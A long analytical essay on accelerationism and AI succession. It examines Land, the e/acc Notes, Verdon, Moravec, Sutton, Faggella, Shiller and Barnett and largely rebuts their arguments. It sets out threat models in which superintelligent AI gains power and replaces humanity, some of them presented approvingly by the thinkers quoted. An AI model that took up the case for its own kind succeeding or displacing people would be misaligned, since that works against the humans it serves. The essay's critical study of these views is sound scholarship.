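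Land anticipated much of the argument for gradual disempowerment by three decades. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that people might still avert, whereas Land treats the outcome as settled and offers little evidence for that. "Meltdown" lists the years in which culture passes thresholds as it speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to 1, so the sequence converges on 2012. Land may have meant this as theatre, but he gives no measurements to support the dates, and humanity did not end in 2012. Positive feedback also has limits in practice. A howling loudspeaker gets no louder than its amplifier allows, and wars, laws and shortages have all interrupted economic growth.

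Alex Williams argued in e-flux in 2013 that Land's vision made less sense than it had in the 1990s, partly because it dismissed politics. He thought capitalism had produced better gadgets but not the promised break with the past. Progress in AI has since weakened that complaint, though people still own the companies that build AI and can still regulate them.

Williams and Nick Srnicek wanted to keep the technology and get rid of capitalism. Land replied in 2017 that anything able to keep speeding society up will turn out to be capital. This is close to a definition, and no evidence could prove him wrong if he counts every lasting source of acceleration as capital. He was right, though, that the left-wing version would struggle. Benjamin Noys, the critic of accelerationism who coined the word, suggests in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that few left-wing accelerationists remain.

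### Why Land welcomes a future without people

Land rejects the standard by which most people would regard human extinction as a decisive objection to any vision of the future. The philosopher Vincent Lê explains in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the magazine Aeon, that Land's lasting aim has been to criticise human narcissism, the habit of seeing ourselves as the centre of reality. Everyone dies, and Land thinks that no human belief or value will ultimately survive either. Around 1988 he hoped that a revolt against capitalism would end this narcissism. By 1993 he thought capitalism would do this better, because a superintelligence would show how limited and accidental our own intelligence is.

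Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes a later passage in which Lê calls the disappearance of everything human "something joyous" for Land, who is committed to knowing reality as it is, even if no human does the knowing. In this view, people can contribute to that knowledge only by getting out of the way. Land found some of this joy in 1990s dance music, which he described as "impending human extinction becoming accessible as a dance-floor".

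Land also thinks objections come too late. In the 2017 essay, he argues that events are speeding up and leaving less time for decisions, so a society that has begun to debate acceleration has probably missed its chance to stop it. In an earlier essay, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, he calls it stupid to think anyone can prevent life from "being phased-out into something new".

Land's position is consistent, but it gives other people little reason to share it. A woman can accept that the universe doesn't revolve around her and still want her children to live. Her love for them doesn't have to last forever to matter now. He also has a value of his own, since he prefers knowledge without humans to human illusions. If the machines that replaced us had no experiences, it is unclear in what sense anyone would know anything.

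### From thermodynamics to the "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared in 2022 on Beff Jezos's newsletter, tries to base a similar view on physics. It is a list of short points, and its main argument runs as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to capture more of it and to preserve and copy itself. Life began in this way, through a process that the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation.
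2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Evolution is a special case of this process. Intelligence speeds it up by helping living things to spot patterns that lead to resources.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too. A footnote credits Land with this idea.
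5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and help to build larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.

Human beings have no special role in this argument. *Notes* says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", unlike transhumanism, the movement to improve people through technology. Some members, including Beff Jezos, call themselves post-humanists. They think consciousness will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is. A dormant machine might indeed survive the trip more easily than a crew, since the nearest star is about 75,000 years away at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. But sending machines to the stars would not require replacing the people on Earth.

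*Notes* also gives a mathematical argument for leaving markets alone. It cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Suppose half of an industry grows by 4 percent a year and half by 6 percent. The variance is 0.01², or 0.0001, so the average growth rate rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If half instead shrinks by 5 percent a year and half grows by 15 percent, the average also starts at 5 percent but rises by about one percentage point a year.

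This is a fair argument for letting many firms try different things, as long as the failures stay small. A thousand restaurants can experiment because one bad kitchen won't make the whole country sick. But an experiment that could do irreversible harm everywhere might leave no one to learn from it. Also, fitness in the theorem means only success in spreading, which weeds and viruses have too.

### What Jeremy England's physics shows

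*Notes* derives its claim about what the universe favours from work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In 1999 Crooks compared the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process in reverse. In simplified form, his result is:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which makes the exponent a number without units. A process that produces entropy equal to ten times k is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

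Crooks's theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, but *Notes* treats it as a comparison between different futures. The theorem helps explain why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. It doesn't imply that you are more likely to drop an egg than to leave it in the fridge, even though dropping it would produce more entropy.

England built on this work in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013). He showed that anything that copies itself must produce at least k × ln(g/d) of entropy for each copy, where g is the rate of copying and d is the rate at which copies turn back into their ingredients. If g is a thousand times d, the minimum is about 6.9k. Producing more entropy than this doesn't necessarily produce more copies. England estimated that *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat required for its growth, which makes it fairly efficient.

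In 2015 England described dissipative adaptation more generally. If two arrangements of matter are otherwise equally likely, matter tends to end up in the one it reaches by absorbing and giving off more energy. But the two are rarely equal in other respects, and a difference in how stable or easy to reach they are can outweigh the effect of dissipation. In 2021 he and colleagues reported experiments with small robots that flapped their arms inside a ring. The robots tended to settle into patterns in which they jostled one another less.

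Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass, and that the universe "wants to produce more entropy". Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, but the law doesn't set how fast it must rise. Some scientists have proposed that complex systems tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, but this is disputed as a general law. For each square metre facing the Sun, the lifeless Moon produces more heat from sunlight than the Earth does, because it absorbs nearly 90 percent of the light, while the Earth, with its bright clouds and ice, absorbs only about 70 percent.

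England has objected to people who draw sweeping conclusions from his work. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), a fictional version of him supplies the physics for an argument against God. The real England, who is religious, replied in the Wall Street Journal that the idea misunderstood both science and the Bible.

### Whether we should want what the universe favours

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that we should help them. Gravity makes things fall, for example, but engineers do nothing wrong when they build bridges that stay up. As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, facts about how things are don't by themselves establish how they ought to be.

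A reader replied to *Notes* with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer, saying it is the "will of the universe" for her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed new life. An accelerationist could answer that civilisation grows faster if the doctor keeps her alive, but then her treatment would depend on her usefulness. If she has retired, the hospital's electricity might contribute more to growth if a data centre used it.

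T. H. Huxley, a defender of Darwin, made the same objection to people who drew moral lessons from evolution. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he argued that societies make ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", in which the strong displace the weak.

E/acc's supporters also have trouble explaining why they should campaign for something they consider inevitable. Breland's Mother Jones article *Merchants of Death* reports that they see faster profit-driven innovation as both morally good and inevitable. Verdon answers that people who expect a better future are more likely to build one. That is plausible, but it also applies to people who hope for a slower or more human future, so we can't use physics to choose between these futures.

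*Notes* also argues, without relying on thermodynamics, that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it. This is a good reason for us to be glad evolution continued, but it doesn't show that *Homo erectus* benefited, since the species is extinct. The argument will appeal mainly to people who take the impersonal view of value, including supporters of Richard Sutton's case for succession.

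### Energy use and flourishing

If using energy were good in itself, things that used more of it would be better. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has compared stars, animals and machines by their power per kilogram, which he treats as a measure of complexity. The table gives approximate figures.

| | Power | Mass | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 2.0 × 10^30 kg | 0.0002 |
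| A person | 100 W | 70 kg | 1.4 |
| A mouse | 0.2 W | 0.02 kg | 10 |
| An AI accelerator card (Nvidia H100 PCIe) | 350 W | 1.2 kg | 290 |
| A toaster | 1,000 W | 1.5 kg | 670 |

Power use per kilogram does not reliably track intelligence. A person uses about 7,000 times as much power per kilogram as the Sun, which seems to support e/acc, but a mouse uses more than a person, and a toaster uses more than an AI card. The comparison also depends on which parts are counted. The card's main chip weighs only a gram or two, so counting the chip alone would raise the card's figure above 100,000 watts per kilogram, but one could equally count only the toaster's heating wire. Nor does using more energy mean that a person is flourishing, since a fever raises energy use by roughly 10 percent for each degree Celsius.

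Verdon could reply that he is interested in the total energy available to a civilisation, since one of his goals is to climb the Kardashev scale. As he explained to Fridman, a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight, Type II harnesses the whole output of the Sun, and Type III does the same for a galaxy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and Type I requires about 174,000 trillion. At 2 percent growth a year, humanity would reach Type I in about 460 years.

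How people reached Type I would matter more than whether they did. Verdon favours nuclear fission in the short term. If reactors on the Earth's surface produced all the power of a Type I civilisation, their waste heat would warm the planet by at least 60°C on a simple calculation. People could avoid this by collecting sunlight that already reaches the Earth, or by moving industry into space. Their wellbeing would be a strong reason to do so, but the amount of power would be the same either way.

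Extra energy, like extra income, helps people most when they have little of it. Iceland uses several times as much energy per person as Switzerland, partly to smelt aluminium, but its people don't live longer.

*Notes* sometimes describes the goal as converting energy into "utility", a word economists often use to mean the satisfaction of people's wants. But it judges a company's utility by what the company does for civilisation, and civilisation by its growth, without counting anyone's wellbeing.

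### Whether unconscious machines would lose out

*Notes* dismisses the worry that intelligence might spread across the galaxy without consciousness. It supposes that consciousness emerges once intelligence reaches a certain scale, and that unconscious "zombie" forms of higher intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

This would be true only if consciousness did something useful that machines could not do as efficiently without it. Some scientists think consciousness makes information from one part of the brain available to the rest, which would help an animal plan. If so, evolution may have favoured it in brains like ours. But engineers might find a different way to share information, just as they built aeroplanes that don't flap their wings.

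Evolution can also remove abilities whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Some Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes, which are useless in the dark. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision accounts for 5 to 15 percent of resting energy use in related fish that can see, depending on their size. If consciousness used energy but gave machines no advantage, competition could eliminate it the same way.

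The argument also fits badly with the rest of *Notes*, which calls capitalism a form of intelligence. Few people think that a stock market feels anything, yet markets have spread across most of the world. Markets do contain conscious people, but Land predicts that capitalism will eventually no longer need them.

Even if conscious machines won the competition, they might not be happy. Pain is widespread among animals because it helps them survive, and a machine that suffered whenever it fell behind its rivals might work harder than a contented one. *Notes* gives no reason to think that competition would favour machines with good lives.

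### Verdon's more humanist position

Verdon put more emphasis on people when he spoke to Fridman in late 2023, shortly after Forbes revealed his identity. He said that in the most likely future, "humans augment themselves with AI", a process he thinks phones and wearable devices have already started. Augmented people would live alongside AI with no biological basis. He accepted that many workers might be AIs and that "we may dilute ourselves", but he expected people to become much more prosperous.

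Verdon models such a society on the company. He sees companies as superintelligences made of people and technology, and he thinks trade already aligns their interests with those of others. He would use markets to align AI too. He thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, so customers would avoid unreliable systems. Independent auditors would appear because buyers would want proof of reliability.

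Liability is a sensible part of this plan, but it works poorly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $50 million sells an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A safety measure that costs $5 million and removes the risk would prevent $100 million in damage on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. The measure would reduce its expected loss by only $500,000, so the company would save money by taking the risk. Governments could require insurance or safety tests, but Verdon is wary of heavy regulation because he thinks established companies would write it to suit themselves.

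Companies are also an imperfect model of alignment. Tobacco companies sold a deadly product for decades to willing customers. Laws eventually restricted them, and some employees leaked documents or testified against them. A company run by AI systems might have no employees who could do this.

Fridman raised an objection from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people control the selection because they run the systems that are useful to them. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. He also said that people working with AI make a powerful combination, and that it was not clear AI alone would beat them.

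The comparison with dogs is encouraging only while people do the choosing. Dogs never became better than their owners at deciding which dogs to breed, but companies might let AI systems decide which AI systems to buy. Chess also suggests that the partnership between people and AI may not last. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner usually adds little. Other kinds of work may give people a more lasting role, especially where customers want to deal with a person.

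Verdon is more worried about concentrated power, and fears that large companies and the government could form a cartel and deny everyone else access to AI. He calls safety "the perfect cover" for centralising power, because no amount of control will make people completely safe. He prefers open-source AI and many competing developers. He compares this to error correction in quantum computers, which spreads information across many parts so that one fault can't destroy it.

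His company, Extropic, develops a new kind of AI hardware and had raised $14.1 million when he spoke to Fridman. He therefore has a commercial interest in a less concentrated chip industry, but the danger he describes is real. Governments with unchecked power killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and AI could give a future dictator police and soldiers who never disobey.

However, wider access to AI would not remove the danger that Hendrycks describes and could make it worse, since in the argument for gradual disempowerment, competition pushes firms to replace people. Measures against concentrated power can therefore conflict with measures against replacement. Verdon's main answer to replacement is augmentation, which will work only if augmented people can keep up with AI.

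### Whether Verdon has changed his mind

Verdon's 2023 forecast is more favourable to people than the one in *Notes*, but his goal is much the same. *Notes* objected to treating transhumanism as the only moral path, though it did not reject augmentation itself. Verdon repeated its comparison between a human-centred view of intelligence and the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. He expected society to converge on whatever arrangement "leads to maximal growth", and said people could either join in or "get left behind".

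He also softened some of the language. *Notes* expresses hope for a "technocapital singularity", but Verdon told Fridman that he doubted AI would take off suddenly and expected steady exponential growth. He described e/acc as a counterweight to excessive caution, and said that he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it. Buterin, whom Verdon debated in 2026, proposed d/acc as an alternative, which Verdon described as an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and its opponents.

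Verdon also gave two reasons that *Notes* lacks: people's self-interest and a responsibility towards the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. These reasons would amount to a real change if they could override the goal of growth, but he did not say that they could. He seems to think that no one will have to choose between growth and human prosperity, because they go together. If the two conflicted, the principle he gave Fridman would still favour growth.

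### What most supporters of e/acc believe

Lê thinks e/acc has little in common with Land's philosophy. He describes its supporters as people who expect competition and new technology to end poverty, war and climate change, whereas Land had no interest in making human life better. Breland also reports that e/acc's supporters distance themselves from Land, though critics say they neglect the role of humans in the future they want.

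Lê's contrast fits Andreessen, whom he quotes, better than it fits *Notes*. Andreessen says the machines work for us. *Notes* borrows from Land and shares his lack of attachment to the human species. The main difference is that Land calls the process nihilistic, whereas *Notes* presents it as a goal people ought to serve.

Many people who use the label probably hold neither view. The New Atlantis treats the movement as an overdue response to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, and a programmer who puts "e/acc" in his profile may only want nuclear power and faster medical research. Verdon told Fridman that the movement has no formal organisation and that anyone can start a new version. He also said that members joke about thermodynamics being their god and enjoy leaving outsiders unsure whether they are serious. So it would be unfair to assume that every supporter accepts human replacement.

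This is a better defence of the supporters than of the philosophy. The programmer doesn't need an argument from thermodynamics to want better medicine. He supports technology because he expects it to help people, so he would have a reason to slow down any technology that harmed them. Someone who followed *Notes* would have a reason to slow it down only if the harm also slowed growth.

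## The case for AI as humanity's successor

The hope that machines will inherit the world from people is older than e/acc and doesn't depend on e/acc's claims about physics. Some supporters predict that nobody will be able to prevent succession, some think it would be good, and a few argue that people ought to bring it about. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a person could accept any one and reject the other two.

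### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early case for AI as humanity's successor in *Mind Children* (1988). To estimate the brain's computing power, he first compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and movement, and concluded that the retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. From the trend in computer prices, he predicted that a supercomputer would have that much power by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

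The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. By 2017, a video game graphics card that cost less than $1,000 could do more than 10 trillion calculations a second. It could not think like a person, so either Moravec underestimated the computing power required or computing power alone isn't enough.

Moravec's picture of the future rests on the idea that humans inherit culture, such as knowledge, tools and customs, as well as genes. So far, culture has needed human brains to carry it from one generation to the next. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will be able to evolve without us. He compared humans to the clay in a theory by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life began with clay crystals and that the organic molecules they helped to form later took over.

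He did not find this sad, because he saw the machines as our descendants. Like grown children, they would leave to seek their fortunes while their elderly parents "silently fade away". They could remember almost everything about us. He also described a way for people to join them, in which a robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake. This raises the question of whether the resulting program would still be the patient. The same question about personal identity makes extreme augmentation hard to judge.

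Much of the argument depends on the word "descendants". A machine could store every human book and song without caring about any of them. To be our heir in the values sense of "pro-human", it would also have to value some of what we value.

### Sutton's four-step argument

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial, error and reward. He argues that succession is coming whether people like it or not. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the argument in four steps:

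1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but some are weaker than others.

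The lack of a world government makes a lasting halt to AI unlikely but not impossible. Countries have restricted technologies without one before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to restrict because it is worth far more money and countries fear falling behind. But only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could slow AI considerably if they agreed to.

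Researchers may well come to understand intelligence if they have enough time, but Sutton's prediction doesn't really depend on that. Intelligent animals evolved without anyone understanding intelligence, and companies already build AI systems whose inner workings they only partly understand.

The claim that progress will continue past the human level is the most convincing of the four. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither limit. Programs surpassed the best people at chess and Go long ago. People could still decide not to build a superintelligence, but that again depends on whether they can act together.

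The claim about power is the weakest. Among humans, intelligence and power are only loosely related. The economist Jay Zagorsky found in 2007 that Americans with higher intelligence scores earned more but were not clearly wealthier after he controlled for other factors. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how governments used it. Sutton could answer that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and us would be much larger than the gap between a physicist and a president, and that chimpanzees do not direct the work of humans. He also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and most goals are easier to achieve with money, energy and allies.

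But what a system does with its abilities depends on its goals. If engineers could reliably build an AI that wanted people to stay in charge, its intelligence would help keep them there. Nobody yet knows how to do this, so Sutton may turn out to be right. But he takes for granted that the engineers will fail or that people will hand over power anyway.

A chain of likely steps can end in a much less likely conclusion. If each of the four steps has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent. Even 41 percent is a serious prospect, but it is too low to justify "inevitable". The conclusion also gives no date and includes futures in which augmented humans hold power. People alive today have a very different stake in being succeeded by machines in 2050 than in being succeeded by their own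 augmented descendants in 3050.

### From inevitable to welcome

Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, but he encourages people to think positively about it. He says people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building an artificial one would be a great success in that effort. He also sees the creation of artificial minds as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Humans can create intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds could understand and deliberately redesign themselves.

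A later stage in the universe's history isn't necessarily a better one, since the last stars burning out will presumably be a later stage too. The hope for minds that people understand depends on researchers learning how AI works before it overtakes us. Otherwise, we will understand AI no better than we understand a child, and it won't share our human nature as a child does.

Sutton thinks we can choose to see such beings as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship alone would not reassure him, because the Nazis were human and he would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state at present. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

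Patel preferred a different comparison with children. Good parents try to raise a son who is honest and refuses to do harm, without planning his whole career, and people could aim for the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents give their children a moral education without first settling what true morality is.

The comparison supports Sutton in one way, because adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestry, so parental love doesn't require a genetic link. But children differ from artificial successors in ways that matter more. They grow up slowly among adults who can correct them, they have the same kinds of needs and feelings as their parents, and they don't usually take their parents' home while their parents still need it. Adoptive parents also decide only for their own family, while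 a company that built a successor to humanity would be deciding for everyone.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, that succession is inevitable, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But someone who builds a superintelligence also pushes the future in a particular direction, with much more force than someone who objects.

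### Faggella's "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. He has two main criteria. The successor must be conscious, with an inner life at least as rich as ours, so a mindless machine that killed everyone would not qualify. It must also be "autopoietic", meaning that it keeps creating and extending itself. Faggella calls all the powers by which a being can act and survive its "potentia", and he wants the successor's potentia to keep growing.

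However, the two criteria omit some things that most people would want in a successor. A conscious AI that keeps discovering new powers but is in constant agony seems to meet both, as does such an AI that enjoys tormenting weaker minds. Faggella could add that the successor must be happy and kind. But then its wellbeing and character would explain why it was worthy, and it would be unclear why its potentia had to keep growing.

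In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

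The guests Samuel spoke to over drinks afterwards wanted different things. Some were transhumanists who hoped to extend their lives and eventually upload their minds. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. This is a shorter form of Moravec's argument and has the same weakness, because learning from people's words doesn't continue their lives, any more than a parrot continues its dead owner's life by repeating what it learned from him.

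It is hard to tell how many people share these views, which critics and some supporters call successionism. Samuel considers them increasingly influential and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the invitation-only event. But attendance doesn't show how common the views are, because such an event will attract sympathisers and people also go to meetings out of curiosity. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier estimates that few people share the belief but says they hold very influential positions. Neither he nor Samuel gives a count.

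### Shiller's moral argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should eventually arrange their own extinction even though they could carry on. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that human minds have, including consciousness and the ability to love.
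2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and other traits that make human lives worse, so artificial lives could be much better than ours.
3. Resources are limited, and the same land, energy and effort would do more good if they supported artificial minds.
4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when it changes which individuals come into existence.
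5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people now alive.
6. Therefore, once such minds are possible, humanity should make way for them.

Shiller proposes that each generation have fewer children, or none, and he rules out force and suicide. The last humans would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that anyone would have a strict duty to take part, and he thinks people may have a right to have children regardless. In a footnote he adds that it would be about as plausible to replace all animal life on Earth too, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Some readers will see this as a reason to reject the argument, and Shiller says that sceptics may treat the whole paper as a reason to give up one of its assumptions.

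The argument depends mainly on the moral principle in the fourth premise. Shiller defends it by comparing it with most people's belief that we shouldn't heat the planet for our own gain. As in Parfit's example of the two policies, most of the people who suffer from the warming would not have existed without it, so it may be worse for nobody. Shiller infers that heating the planet must be wrong because it leads to less wellbeing overall. We would then also have a reason to choose more wellbeing whenever doing so requires little sacrifice.

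Another possible explanation for the same judgment is that we owe future people decent conditions, such as a liveable climate, but not the best possible lives. A couple would act badly if they knowingly conceived a child who would live in lasting pain when they could have had a healthy one by waiting a month. But few people would criticise them for having an ordinary healthy child when a clinic could have given them a much happier and more intelligent one. On this view, we wrong our successors if we leave them a ruined planet, but humans who can expect decent lives don't have to make way for beings with better ones. Shiller could fairly object that any threshold for a decent life is arbitrary, but many people will find that easier to accept than his conclusion.

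He raises objections to his own argument and answers them. One is that our imperfections give life depth, since an achievement means more to someone who could have failed. He replies that designers could give artificial minds weaknesses too, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Another is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He thinks repairing a body that nobody designed for repair would be harder than starting afresh, and that even perfect humans would need farmland and a lot of space.

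The last objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and pandas do. Shiller answers that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. But if such a small population could remain with almost no downside, his argument supports shrinking humanity drastically but gives no strong reason to end it.

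### Barnett on extinction by asteroid and by AI

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, wrote the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* in January 2026. He does not want AI to replace people, and says that replacing them would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion now alive, but he denies that it would be a disaster on a cosmic scale.

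Barnett challenges Nick Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that a civilisation spread across space could support so many lives, more than 10^23, that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs the benefit of faster progress. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that leaves a dead planet. But he argues that if AI systems killed everyone, they would still exist and could build their own civilisation. For Bostrom's argument to apply, someone who counts value impartially would have to show that the AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his briefer posts, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view.

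Barnett then weighs the interests of living people. He would accept a one-year delay to AI if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. These choices make sense if advanced AI would prevent most of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by ten points would save 800 million lives on average, far more than a year's deaths. Lowering it by one point would save 80 million, far fewer than the 600 million deaths in ten years. Barnett's own estimate of the lives lost to a ten-year delay is even higher, at nearly a billion.

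This calculation gives no weight to the survival of the human species as such. It also relies on AI curing most diseases and ageing soon after it arrives. If that took thirty years, or if only the rich could afford the treatments, many of the people in his total would die anyway.

### A village with a choice

A small example shows how much depends on one's view of value. A village has 100 people and enough resources for 100 humans in each generation. The villagers can keep having children, or they can stop and leave everything to digital persons, who need fewer resources and enjoy life more. If they stop, they would miss having children, so their own lives would go slightly less well.

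| | Human children | Digital successors |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers now alive | 100 at 80 | 100 at 75 |
| Each of the next three generations | 100 at 80 | 500 at 95 |
| Total wellbeing | 32,000 | 150,000 |
| Average wellbeing | 80 | 93.75 |

On the impersonal view, the villagers should choose replacement whether they care about the total or the average. On the person-affecting view, they should refuse, because all 100 villagers would lose 5 units and nobody would gain.

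But the person-affecting view protects the villagers, not the human species. Suppose the machines also cured the villagers' illnesses and kept them company so well that their wellbeing rose to 85 without children. Everyone now alive would be better off, and the children they never had would have no complaint, so the same view would support replacing humanity. People who want humanity to continue even in that case need a different kind of reason.

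### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Supporters of succession often call a preference for humans over AI speciesism, as Larry Page reportedly did in an argument with Elon Musk. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a being's species matters no more in itself than a person's race or sex, so a pig's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human. If so, it is hard to see why it should matter that a mind runs on silicon.

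This is a good argument against ignoring the interests of digital persons, if there are any, but it doesn't show that it would be permissible for them to replace us. Racial equality doesn't make it permissible for a happier race to replace a less happy one, even gently. Getting from equal consideration to replacement requires the further premise that people matter mainly for the wellbeing they have, so we may replace them with others who would have more. Many opponents of speciesism reject that premise.

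Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and have hopes and dreams, yet he bets that even Page would side with humanity. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that the aliens' plan violates basic rights to life, liberty and property, and shows that they are less superior than they think. This objection applies to violent replacement but not to Shiller's peaceful version.

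Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thought nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view from which things could be important. In his view, we value things from a human point of view, and people who try to judge humanity from a cosmic one have kept a religious habit of thought after giving up the religion. Samuel takes the same position in her Vox report, writing that value is always value to someone.

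Williams also distinguished loyalty to humans from racism. Racists rarely treat skin colour as a sufficient reason for what they do. They usually claim, falsely, that the people they mistreat are stupid or dangerous. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for pulling a stranger out of a river, and it doesn't rest on a false belief about her. Williams, too, imagined aliens who were wise, fair and well-meaning, and who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be a reasonable question to ask a human being who sided with them.

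The obvious reply is that people have asked that question in every ethnic war, often to silence those with moral objections. It is therefore safer to use Williams's argument only in defence, to explain why people need no one's permission to want humanity to survive. It does not excuse cruelty towards other minds, and Williams himself thought that we should care about the suffering of animals.

### Keeping what already exists

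The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist replacement that does not depend on species. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that we should be biased in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose you own a good painting, and a dealer offers to burn it and give you a slightly better one. If you care only about how beautiful the painting is, you should agree. Most people who loved the painting would refuse, because they value that particular thing. Cohen thought that someone who is always ready to exchange what she has for something better doesn't really value it.

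This applies even to peaceful replacement. Individual humans will die in any case, but humanity can outlive them if new people keep joining it, as a language or a college can. Letting humanity end because something better has become available would be treating it like the painting.

Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could justify losing something of value, and Shiller claims that the gain would be very large. Cohen gave no formula for how strong the bias toward existing things should be, which is a matter of judgment. Once valuable artificial minds existed, the bias would also give people the same kind of reason not to switch them off in favour of a better model.

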